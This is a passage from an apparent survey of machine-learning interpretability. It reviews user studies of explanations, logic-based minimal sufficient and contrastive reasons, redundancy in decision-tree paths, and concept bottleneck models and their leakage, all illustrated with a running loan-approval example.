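The study has several weaknesses, though. Judging by the percentages, the main comparison used only two questions for each model. Everyone answered the questions about the separate curves first, after a warm-up with that format, then the questions about the heatmaps without an equivalent warm-up. The researchers warn that they did not balance the order or the difficulty of the data. The model also predicts a number, so the results are about reading additive models in general rather than classification. Even with the better format, people got nearly half of the answers wrong.

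### Following a tree that plays a game

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to follow a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had trained a neural network to play the game and then fitted the tree to copy its moves. Participants saw the tree and four game states, worked out which move the tree would make in each, and rated how much they trusted the tree.

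The tree tests 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen, rather than anything recognisable, such as a nearby ghost. A participant might learn that "feature 2" was 6909.615. This makes the task an unusually pure test of whether people can carry out the steps, since someone could reach the correct leaf without knowing whether the move was meant to reach food or escape a ghost.

Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but their evidence is thin. They chart the answers, times and trust ratings without stating an overall accuracy. They did not compare the tree with a second model, so even a high score would not show that it was easier to follow than an alternative. The tree in the paper is also a shortened version of the one that plays the game, so a person could follow it perfectly and still name a move the full tree would not make.

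It is also hard to tell exactly what participants had to do, because the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the printed tree begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The study is best treated as a demonstration of the task rather than as evidence that people can do it.

### Correct predictions with the wrong rule

The best recent evidence on the difference between predicting a model's decisions and knowing its rule comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations lead to better understanding, as developers of explanation methods usually assume. They used meaningless abstract curves because most earlier studies had used images, where people can often recognise the object themselves and may not need the explanation.

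Each curve rose and fell at random across 200 points, and the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) covering 30 of them. The random part contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not easily pick out the important one. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve on which an AI had supposedly based its decision. There was no AI. The researchers had fixed every classification in advance so that they could control exactly how correct the heatmaps were.

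The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and divided them into four groups. One group saw heatmaps that covered the right region completely, apart from some added noise. For the other three groups, they moved the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the real peak or valley. The 70% group's heatmaps were shifted by only nine points on the 200-point curve.

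Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's supposed answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Average accuracy of predictions | Described the correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69% | 14 (27%) |
| 85% | 51 | 63% | 17 (33%) |
| 70% | 50 | 54% | 4 (8%) |
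| 55% | 48 | 53% | 2 (4%) |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two least correct kinds of heatmap learned almost nothing. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because people were already close to guessing at 70%. It is less clear whether an 85% correct heatmap is worse than a perfect one. The average was nearly 7 points lower, but the plausible range runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. The study therefore does not support the claim that an explanation method is safe as long as it is 85% faithful.

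Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance, so the average of 69% describes few of them well. The researchers could not explain why so many people failed. Part of the reason may be that the heatmap only showed where to look, and participants still had to discover that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

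Successful predictions did not always mean that people had found the rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the correct pattern, nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend, and two described none. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right out of 20. Some participants may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Others may have relied on something that coincided with the peaks and valleys. Similarly, in the earlier example where applying in person coincided with having a guarantor, a clerk could predict the decisions but give the wrong reason.

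People could also know the rule without predicting well. In the group with 85% correct heatmaps, 17 participants described the right pattern, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. They may have known to look for a peak or a valley but looked in slightly the wrong place. With perfect heatmaps, however, 12 of the 14 people who described the pattern also scored highly.

The descriptions are a less reliable measure than the predictions. Two researchers classified the descriptions independently and agreed on 86.5% before discussing the rest, and a participant who only mentioned "peaks" could count as having found the rule. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether inaccurate heatmaps drew people's attention away from the right place or just failed to help. Real explanation methods may also fail in ways other than highlighting a region slightly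 to one side.

If a bank tested its staff only on predicting its model's decisions, it might approve people who would then give applicants false reasons. Asking staff to state the rule as well would identify many of these people, though it would also fail some who use the right rule but cannot put it into words.

### Feeling that one understands

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they did. The share was 40% for the 70% correct heatmaps and 37% for the 55% correct ones. Hardly anyone in those last two groups could predict the AI or describe its rule, so some participants thought they understood the AI without having found its rule.

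With perfect heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better (correlations between 0.28 and 0.43). With the less correct heatmaps, most of the correlations were close to zero. This is a problem for evaluating explanations by asking users, because ratings were informative only when the explanations were already correct, and users of a real system usually can't check that.

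Hase and Bansal found a similar gap in 2020. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. Higher ratings did not clearly go with greater accuracy when the students predicted the system's output themselves. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. The combination of methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly connected, but not strongly enough to make ratings a good substitute for a test.

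People can also give higher ratings to a display that contains less of the trace. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, studied a model that estimates the risk of arm swelling after treatment for breast cancer. The model has 301 rules, and several can apply to the same patient. They showed 30 people the estimated risk for four patients in three forms: with the rules that applied, with a chart of the contributing factors, and with a list of those factors and their weights.

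Participants rated the chart and the list as clearly more interpretable and more useful than the rules. AI experts gave similar ratings to everyone else, so unfamiliarity with rules is probably not the main explanation. But the list omits the conditions that connect a patient's details to the estimated risk, so a doctor could not check it against a patient's record, as they could with the rules. For example, the list might give body mass index a weight of 85% without showing the value at which a rule starts to apply. The weights reflect how often a factor appears in the rules, not how much the risk would change if the factor changed.

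The participants may have had good reason to prefer the list, since a doctor deciding what to discuss with a patient may need the main factors more than the rules. But Umbrico and colleagues did not test whether anyone could use the displays to predict or explain a risk, so the higher ratings show a preference rather than better understanding. Slack and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson with the same limitation. It found that people perceived decision trees as more understandable than rules, but it measured only their perceptions.

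Plausibility is also an impression. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who asked people to judge how plausible rules were, define it roughly as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation. They point out that a model that always predicts the most common class is very easy to interpret but rarely plausible. If a lender approved nearly everyone, a model that always predicted "approve" would be easy to trace and usually correct, but few applicants would accept it as a reason for the decision.

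## Does an interpretable model explain itself when it predicts?

Rudin's claim that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations" rests on a short argument:

1. An explanation of a prediction should match what the model computed.
2. An interpretable model shows what it computes.
3. Reading the model therefore gives an explanation that is faithful by design.

This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations of black boxes, because these explanations can reproduce a model's outputs while citing features the model never used. If the lender shows our applicant the tree's trace, she knows the tree worked that way. But the argument establishes only that the trace is faithful, and she may want to know why the lender approved her. The trace reads "income is not high; there is a guarantor; approve". Both conditions are true of her, yet she could easily conclude,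 wrongly, that her low income helped or that a pay rise would endanger the loan.

### Reasons that settle a decision

Since about 2018, researchers in logic-based explainability have tried to give exact answers to "why" questions about classifiers. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys the field and defines two kinds of answer. Write κ for the function that the classifier computes and v for the input in question. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if fixing those features fixes the prediction:

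for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which we cannot drop any feature. Its technical name is an abductive explanation.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not another class?" A set C of features could change the decision if

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside C, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

It is a contrastive explanation if no smaller part of C could do the same.

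For our applicant, v is (0, 1) and the decision is to approve. Fixing only the guarantor is sufficient, because the lender then approves her whatever her income is. Fixing only her income is not sufficient, because the lender would reject her without the guarantor. Fixing both features is sufficient but not minimal, so the guarantor is her only minimal sufficient reason. It is also her only contrastive explanation, since removing the guarantor changes the decision and raising her income does not.

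| Applicant (A, B) | Trace of the income-first tree | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | income not high, no guarantor, reject | both features together | income; guarantor |
| (0, 1) | income not high, guarantor, approve | guarantor | guarantor |
| (1, 0) | income high, approve | income | income |
| (1, 1) | income high, approve | income; guarantor | both features together |

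The last row has a different problem. The trace gives one minimal sufficient reason but omits the other, so it doesn't show that this applicant would still get the loan after losing the well-paid job.

*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) describes how the last two columns are related. A change can alter the decision only if it changes a feature in every sufficient reason, so every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient reason.

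A decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender wants proof of identity, address and income, accepts either of two documents for each, and also requires a signature. If an applicant signs and sends all six documents, one document from each pair and the signature would have been enough, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal sufficient reasons. There are only four contrastive explanations: the signature, or both documents from any one pair. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* uses trees of this form to prove that the number of reasons can grow exponentially. With 200 pairs, the tree has 1,203 nodes and one decision has at least 2²⁰⁰ reasons. A decision may therefore have no single reason, and someone has to choose which one to give.

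### Paths that include too much

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies these definitions to trees. A complete path is always sufficient, because every input that meets all its conditions ends at the same leaf. But a path may be redundant, meaning that it includes conditions that are unnecessary for the prediction. Our applicant's path is redundant in this way, because one of its two conditions is enough for the prediction.

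Rearranging the tree only moves the problem to other applicants. If the tree tests for the guarantor first, our applicant's trace shrinks to one line. But an applicant with a high income and no guarantor now gets the trace "no guarantor; income is high; approve", although the high income alone is enough for approval.

Izza and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the lender approves anyone who has at least one of m qualifications. Whichever qualification the tree tests first, "yes" leads to approval and "no" leaves the same problem with one qualification fewer. The tree therefore has a path to approval with m − 1 noes and a final yes, which uses m features where one is sufficient. With 30 qualifications, that path lists 29 missing qualifications that are irrelevant to the approval. The proof covers every tree that represents the rule exactly and does not repeat tests.

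The theorem doesn't show that such long traces are common. If all combinations of the 30 qualifications were equally common, only about one applicant in a billion would follow that path, and half would get approval at the first test. But nearly all the rest would have at least one irrelevant line in their trace.

Some trees have no redundancy. If a lender approved only people with exactly one of the two loan features, every path would need both tests. Izza and colleagues prove that trees without redundancy can represent only a restricted class of functions, and expect them to be very unusual in practice.

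The best-known example from Izza and colleagues is a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. It was built by OSDT, a program that searches for the best tree while keeping it small, with interpretability as a goal. One path has five conditions: X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners, and does not hold the centre, the top-left corner or the bottom-left corner. Izza and colleagues kept X in the two right-hand corners and checked all eight combinations of the other three features. The tree's prediction never changed. The two right-hand corners are therefore sufficient for the prediction, and the other three conditions, 60% of the path, are redundant.

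Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss the same path in *No silver bullet*. They propose calling a model comprehensible if a person can find a minimal sufficient reason by inspecting it, without a program, and argue that most people could not find the two corners. They support this claim with examples rather than a test on people, but it seems likely, given how many people struggled just to follow a tree in Slack and colleagues' experiment.

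### How much of a path is redundant?

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One was Interpretable AI, which is designed specifically to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The other was ITI, an older program that tends to produce deeper trees.

| Average across datasets | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with redundant features | 32.1% | 46.9% |
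| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

Individual trees differ widely from these averages. In the Interpretable AI tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths were redundant, and 89% of possible inputs followed one of them. A tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths. The shares of inputs count every possible combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real case has.

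*No silver bullet* avoids this by measuring redundancy on the actual cases in each dataset. On the worst dataset for Interpretable AI trees, an average of about 60% of the features in an explanation read off the tree were redundant. On the worst dataset for rule lists, the average was about 50%. The averages were lower on the other datasets, and on many datasets at least some cases had no redundancy.

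Making trees as small as possible does not solve the problem. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from OSDT and its successor, GOSDT, and between 55% and 75% of the paths in each included unnecessary conditions. Another published tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will be arrested again. The path includes the absence of juvenile crimes, but the age and prior offences are enough for the prediction. A judge who read the path could think that the clean juvenile record had counted against the person.

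Deep trees have much longer redundant paths. In a tree trained on thyroid records, one path had 40 tests, while each of its three minimal sufficient reasons used only five or six features. Part of that gap arises because ITI's trees often test the same feature several times at different thresholds. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions were redundant on one of the longest paths in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease. A doctor given that path would have to work out which of the patient's details had decided the diagnosis.

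### Rules that leave something out

A rule list can have the opposite fault. A program checks the rules in order, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the class. Suppose a lender uses this list:

1. If the applicant is bankrupt, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

For an applicant who is not bankrupt and has a guarantor, the second rule decides. If the lender's letter quotes only that rule ("you have a guarantor, so we approved your loan"), that reason is not sufficient, because the lender refuses bankrupt applicants even if they have a guarantor. The minimal sufficient reason is that the applicant has a guarantor and is not bankrupt. The word "otherwise" stands for "not bankrupt", so a full trace is sufficient if it includes the first rule and shows that it did not apply.

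The last rule is even less informative because it has no condition of its own. A refused applicant who is not bankrupt would learn nothing from it, even though lacking a guarantor is enough for a refusal whether or not the applicant is bankrupt.

In a longer list of rules, the rule that decides a case can include a condition the prediction doesn't need and leave out one it does. *No silver bullet* gives an example with six yes/no features, where the deciding rule requires features 2, 4 and 6 to be 1. These three conditions are not sufficient, because an earlier rule would give the opposite class if features 1 and 3 were both 1. One minimal sufficient reason is that feature 3 is 0 and features 4 and 6 are 1. It includes feature 3, which is not in the deciding rule, and omits feature 2, which the rule requires.

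Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest how a reader could find a sufficient set. The reader starts with the features in the deciding rule, then goes through the earlier rules that would have given a different class and adds the feature in the first condition that failed in each. The resulting set is correct but may not be minimal, because a later rule might have given the same class. To check whether it is minimal, the reader has to look at the rules after the deciding one as well as those before it.

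### Can a refused applicant change the decision?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the input would change a rule list's prediction. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is an altered application, which the computer can check by running it through the list. NP-complete problems, such as the one about ReLU networks that Barceló and colleagues studied, are the hardest in this class. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and finding one would provide fast methods for all the others.

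The proof starts from satisfiability, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some combination of yes/no values meets every requirement in a set. One requirement might be "has a payslip, a guarantor or a house", and another "has a tax return, has a guarantor or is not self-employed". In outline, we turn each requirement into a rule that refuses anyone who fails it, such as "if there is no payslip, no guarantor and no house, refuse". We add a final rule that approves everyone else. A refused applicant can then get an approval only if some combination of values meets every requirement. A fast way to answer the question about rule lists would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

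*No silver bullet* goes too far in concluding that interpretability is "unattainable" for answering why-not questions about rule lists. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as lists grow, and anyone can answer the question for the three-rule list above. The proof also assumes that we have only the list, whereas a lender usually has records of people it approved. Any one of these records shows that approval is possible. The lender could start from that record and change its values to the refused applicant's one at a time, keeping each change only if the list still approves. The differences that remain show changes that would be enough to get the applicant approved, though there may be a smaller set, and the applicant may be unable to make some of them.

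Programs for NP-hard problems are also often fast in practice, as Marques-Silva notes in a survey. In the experiments in *No silver bullet*, checking an explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second per case for both trees and rule lists. The result therefore counts against the idea that a person can always work out the answer by reading the list, but it is not a reason to avoid rule lists.

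### When the rule is the reason

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, show when a reader can safely take a rule as the explanation. They study unordered rule sets and treat a tree as a rule set with one rule for each path. If a rule applies to an input and cannot overlap with any rule for a different class, its features are sufficient for the prediction. If no rules for different classes overlap anywhere in the set and the rule has no redundant conditions, its features are a minimal sufficient reason.

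A condition in a rule is redundant if the rest of the rule implies it. For example, if only adults can have a salary, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need to require that the person is over 10. A condition is also redundant if dropping it would extend the rule only to inputs that other rules already put in the same class.

The loan tree has this latter kind of redundancy. If we drop "income is not high" from our applicant's path, the path also covers people with both a high income and a guarantor, whom the tree approves anyway. The condition keeps two approving paths from overlapping, because an input can follow only one path in a tree, but it does not support the approval. A rule set can avoid this redundancy because its rules may overlap when they agree, as in "approve if income is high; approve if there is a guarantor; otherwise refuse". Each approving rule is a minimal sufficient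 reason as it stands.

Siala and colleagues found that widely used software rarely produces models that meet their conditions. About half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in rule sets from Orange, a data-mining package, and 99% did in those from another program, Boomer. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it combines many of them to improve accuracy, but this means that no single rule can serve as the explanation.

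Trees have no overlaps, but most had redundant conditions. With scikit-learn, a standard Python library, 175 of 196 classification trees had the same kind of redundancy as the loan tree, and the analysis ran out of time on 21. In the affected trees, an average of 33% of the conditions were redundant. With Interpretable AI, 135 of 177 trees had this redundancy, and the average was 10%. Tools that search for the best tree seem to reduce redundancy without removing it.

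### Is redundancy a serious fault?

Izza and colleagues argue that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are succinct. A defender of Rudin's argument can reject that definition.

A redundant path is still a faithful account of what the tree did. The tree tested our applicant's income, the answer was no, and she then needed a guarantor to be approved by that route. Rudin's argument requires only that faithfulness. Readers who conclude that low income helped are wrongly assuming that every condition in an explanation favoured the result. A lender that sends applicants the raw path can expect many of them to make this natural assumption, and could prevent the mistake by adding that income made no difference.

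For trees, a program can find such sentences very quickly. It starts with all the features on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. If the remaining features are compatible with a path to another class, it puts the dropped feature back. In the loan tree, the only path to rejection requires that the applicant have no guarantor. The program can drop income because our applicant's guarantor still rules out that path. It must then keep the guarantor, because nothing else would rule the path out.

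With the Interpretable AI trees, Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from a tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. This speed is consistent with Bassan and colleagues' finding that the local task is hard for trees, because Bassan and colleagues were looking for the smallest reason. The program above finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, but another reason might have fewer features.

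This speed is a good argument for using trees, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge. But the explanation still comes from a separate program run after training, not from the tree itself, so it is post hoc, although it is exact.

The more basic disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assume that people who have to act on a prediction seldom care how the model works inside. On that assumption, a list of the features that settled the decision is a better explanation than a path. But an auditor checking the record for errors needs to see the income test, even if it didn't affect this decision. Someone who suspects that the lender asks about an irrelevant or illegal feature also needs to see every test, because removing redundant conditions would hide that the lender had looked at the feature.

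A minimal sufficient reason can also be longer than it needs to be. The definition requires the prediction to stay the same for every combination of the other features, including impossible ones. Suppose a lender refuses anyone under 18 and then approves anyone with a high income. The minimal sufficient reason for an approval is being an adult with a high income. But if nobody under 18 has a high income, a high income alone is enough for any real applicant. Siala and colleagues deal with this by adding background knowledge to the definitions, but somebody has to supply that knowledge and may get it wrong. Miller found that people's why questions are usually contrastive, so many applicants would learn more from the contrastive explanation.

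### Different trees, same reasons

Minimal sufficient reasons depend only on the class a model assigns to each input. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* proves that trees with identical predictions have identical sufficient reasons. The guarantor is the reason for our applicant's approval in both the income-first and guarantor-first trees, although only one of them tests her income. The weighted sum and the network compute the same function as the trees, so the reason is the same for them.

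The question "why did the model approve her?" has two answers. The first describes how this particular model reached the result, so it changes if the lender swaps one tree for an equivalent one. People can get this answer from an interpretable model by reading it. The second identifies the features that settled the result. It is the same for any model that makes the same predictions, including a black box, though it may be much harder to find there.

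McTavish and colleagues, who counted the equivalent trees in 2025, also wanted a description that would not depend on the order of the tests. They use the Quine–McCluskey method, from the 1950s, to convert each tree into a shortest logical formula for each class. Both loan trees become "high income or guarantor". The formula shows the reasons, and that a clerk can ignore a blank income field if there is a guarantor.

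The later paper accepts these aims but criticises the method because the conversion can take exponentially long. On a 45-node tree designed to be difficult, the standard software had not finished after 150,000 seconds, or nearly 42 hours. The paper's own program, which works directly with the tree's paths, found a minimal sufficient reason in a 1,203-node tree of the same design in less than two seconds.

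Some functions also have several equally short formulas, so two equivalent trees could get different formulas and wrongly appear to disagree. To prevent this, McTavish and colleagues required the procedure to sort its inputs and always make the same choices. The later paper agrees that their proof is valid under those conditions, but objects that nobody has formally shown that the software meets them. It corrects the method but doesn't dispute that many good trees differ only in form.

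### Models with short reasons for every decision

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a family of models interpretable if there is a number k such that every decision by every model in the family has a minimal sufficient reason with at most k features. For yes/no features, a model meets this limit exactly when we can write both its approvals and its refusals as lists of alternatives, each alternative having at most k conditions. Such a list is called a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). For the loan rule, the approvals are "high income" or "guarantor", and the refusals are "no high income and no guarantor", so k is 2.

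The lender with 30 qualifications does badly by this standard. One qualification is enough to explain an approval, but a refusal depends on the absence of all 30. The refused applicant's path through the tree is long but has no redundant steps, and no better tree or program could shorten the reason.

A tree with at most k levels always meets Cooper and colleagues' definition, because no path has more than k conditions. They point out that for weighted sums, rule lists, random forests (collections of trees that vote) and neural networks, the reasons for a decision may get longer as the number of features grows. Their definition is therefore much stricter than Rudin's, which includes small weighted sums and rule lists.

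Some models have short reasons for their decisions even though every tree that represents them has a long path. Suppose a lender runs five checks and approves anyone who passes at least three. Any three passes guarantee approval and any three failures guarantee refusal, so k is 3. Whatever order a tree runs the checks in, an applicant could have two passes and two failures after four of them, so every tree for this rule needs a path with five tests.

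Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every decision has a reason that uses at most k features, kᵏ different reasons are enough for each class, however many features there are. With two classes and a k of 3, all possible decisions can be explained with at most 54 reasons, which would fit on a few pages. If k is 5, the limit is 6,250.

Short contrastive explanations are a weaker guarantee than short sufficient reasons. If a lender approves people who have an even number of the 30 qualifications it checks, changing any one of them reverses the decision. Every contrastive explanation then has a single feature, but a sufficient reason has to include all 30. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a short sufficient reason, every decision also has a short contrastive explanation.

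They then define a new type of model, the nested k-DNF, which has this property by construction, and report that it is competitive with decision trees on various datasets. But the property concerns length, and only experiments can show whether people understand a reason with three features better than a path with five. The earlier experiments found clearer benefits for speed than for accuracy.

### What a path cannot show

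A minimal sufficient reason can still fail to convey the idea behind a rule. Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose monthly income exceeds their monthly outgoings, and both amounts lie between €0 and €3,200. On a graph with outgoings as x and income as y, the boundary between approval and refusal is the diagonal line y = x. A weighted sum can represent this boundary exactly by subtracting outgoings from income and approving if the result is positive. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only draw horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it must approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

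One such tree first splits both features at €1,600. This settles two of the four resulting squares, because the tree approves everyone with a high income and low outgoings and refuses everyone with a low income and high outgoings. It then splits the other two squares in the same way and repeats the process on the squares that remain unsettled. After five rounds, 32 squares remain along the diagonal, each €100 wide, and a last test on outgoings divides each of them in half. The tree has 126 leaves, and its longest paths have eleven tests. If applicants were spread evenly over the graph, the tree would misclassify one in 128.

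Someone with outgoings of €1,240 and an income of €1,290 goes through eleven tests before the tree approves the loan. The tests establish that the outgoings are between €1,200 and €1,250 and the income is between €1,200 and €1,300. The path would have no redundancy by Izza and colleagues' measure, which counts features, because the decision depends on both income and outgoings. But nine of the tests are unnecessary, since the tree approves anyone with outgoings below €1,250 and an income of at least €1,200. Neither the full path nor the shortened one shows that the income is greater than the outgoings, which a reader could discover by plotting all 126 leaves but not from the trace of one decision.

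An applicant with the same outgoings but an income of only €1,210 follows the same path to approval, which is a mistake by the lender's own standard. The trace is faithful and the reason is sufficient, but neither reveals the mistake.

A path also cannot show why training produced a rule, or whether a feature has any effect on the outcome the lender cares about. Two lenders could train on different records and end up with identical loan trees. In the first lender's records, guarantors paid the instalments borrowers missed, while in the second's, people with guarantors came from wealthier families and would have repaid without help. Our applicant would get the same trace, minimal sufficient reason and contrastive explanation from both lenders.

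Suppose a low-income applicant whom both lenders have refused persuades a friend to act as guarantor. Both trees will approve the new application, as the contrastive explanation correctly predicts. The guarantor makes the loan safer for the first lender, but the second lender's records give no reason to think the same of its loan. Only someone who knows how those borrowers came to repay could tell the two cases apart.

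## Can a model be built to give its reasons with its answer?

Some designers build classifiers that output their reasons together with the class. Mumuni and Mumuni call such models ante-hoc explainable. They distinguish these from inherently interpretable models, such as small decision trees, because the designer has to add something to make an ante-hoc explainable model readable.

Four designs are common: self-explaining networks, concept bottleneck models, prototype networks, and language models that write a justification. We can ask the same three questions about each. Did the stated reason help produce the answer? Does its label mean what a reader takes it to mean? Can a person use the reason to predict or check the decision?

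### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the ordinary weighted sum and let the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The model works in three steps:

1. One network turns the input x into a few concept values h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), each stating how strongly a concept is present.
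2. Another network, usually a larger one, computes a weight θᵢ(x) for each concept.
3. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. It outputs the values and weights as the explanation.

In the loan case, the concepts can be the two features, with the same bias of −1. For someone with both a high income and a guarantor, the original formula has weights of 2 and 2, so the total is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. A self-explaining network could approve the same person with weights of 4 and −2, because −1 + 4 − 2 = 1. The sum is correct, but the applicant would conclude that having a guarantor had counted against her.

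Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty during training. When the concepts are the raw features, the penalty is the size of ∇f(x) − θ(x), where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output rises with each feature and θ(x) lists the weights. A weight of −2 on the guarantor would add a large penalty if the output rose with the guarantor's value. The penalty also keeps the weights similar for similar inputs. On handwritten digits, even the strongest setting lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

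The model does get its answer by adding up the products, but the network that produces the weights is itself a black box. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola criticise an earlier design for showing which words of a text it used but not how it used them, and a similar criticism applies to their own weights. The penalty also concerns tiny changes to the input, but whether an applicant has a guarantor can't change by a tiny amount.

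A bigger problem is that the concepts a network learns on its own have no names, so readers have to guess what each one means from the training examples that activate it most. For one digit concept, those examples were mostly 7s, and the paper suggests that it stands for diagonal strokes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a self-explaining network trained on knee X-rays had learned the features that radiologists use. Simple probes recovered those features from it with an average error of 0.68, no better than from an ordinary network. Models trained to predict the features had an error of about 0.53.

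Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged clarity by looking at examples themselves, so their paper has no evidence on whether other people can use the explanations.

### Named concepts first, then the class

Koh and colleagues supply the names in advance. Their concept bottleneck model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g predicts a set of named concepts from the input and f predicts the class from those concepts alone. Training requires cases labelled with both. For the X-rays, ten clinical features such as bone spurs lead to a grade for arthritis. For photographs of birds, 112 attributes such as wing colour lead to one of 200 species.

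Suppose that our applicant's form arrives as a scan, and that the lender uses the loan formula for f:

1. The network g reads the scan and outputs 0.1 for "high income" and 0.9 for "guarantor".
2. The formula gives −1 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1, which is positive, so the lender approves.
3. A clerk notices that the guarantor never signed and changes the guarantor score to 0.
4. The formula now gives −1 + 0.2 + 0 = −0.8, so the lender rejects.

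The designers' main argument for these models is that people can correct them this way. In the X-ray experiment, replacing two predicted concepts with the true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Raising the scores of concepts known to be present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. The edits fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and changed fewer than 3% of the right ones.

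If editing a score changes the class, the score must take part in the decision. This is an advantage over a post hoc explanation, which a user can edit without affecting the model. But the edit doesn't show that the score measures what its name suggests. In both experiments, the corrections came from labels in the data rather than from people. Koh and colleagues say it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist working with the model does better than either alone.

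### What a concept score can hide

Concept scores are usually decimals, which leaves room for information that the name doesn't mention. Imagine that the lender's past staff also refused applicants with heavy debts, and that debt is not among the named concepts. Joint training, which rewards the model for predicting both the concepts and the past decisions, could change the formula to −8 + 10 × income + 10 × guarantor. It could also teach g to give a lower guarantor score to people with heavy debts. For applicants with an income score of 0, the result might be:

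| Applicant | Guarantor score | Rounded for the reader | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, no heavy debts | 0.9 | yes | 1 | approve |
| Guarantor, heavy debts | 0.7 | yes | −1 | reject |
| No guarantor | 0.1 | no | −7 | reject |

Every rounded score is correct, so the model has perfect concept accuracy, yet two people with the same stated reasons get opposite decisions. The screen already shows that the applicant with heavy debts has a guarantor, but if a clerk confirms this and sets the score to 1, the total rises to 2 and the lender approves.

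Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a score carries extra information about the class, from inter-concept leakage, where it carries information about another concept. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether someone is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

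*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores for both kinds. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use the one for task leakage:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. The formula compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c. Suppose half of the applicants in the table have a guarantor and half of those have heavy debts. Knowing who has a guarantor removes 38% of the uncertainty about the decision, while the model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

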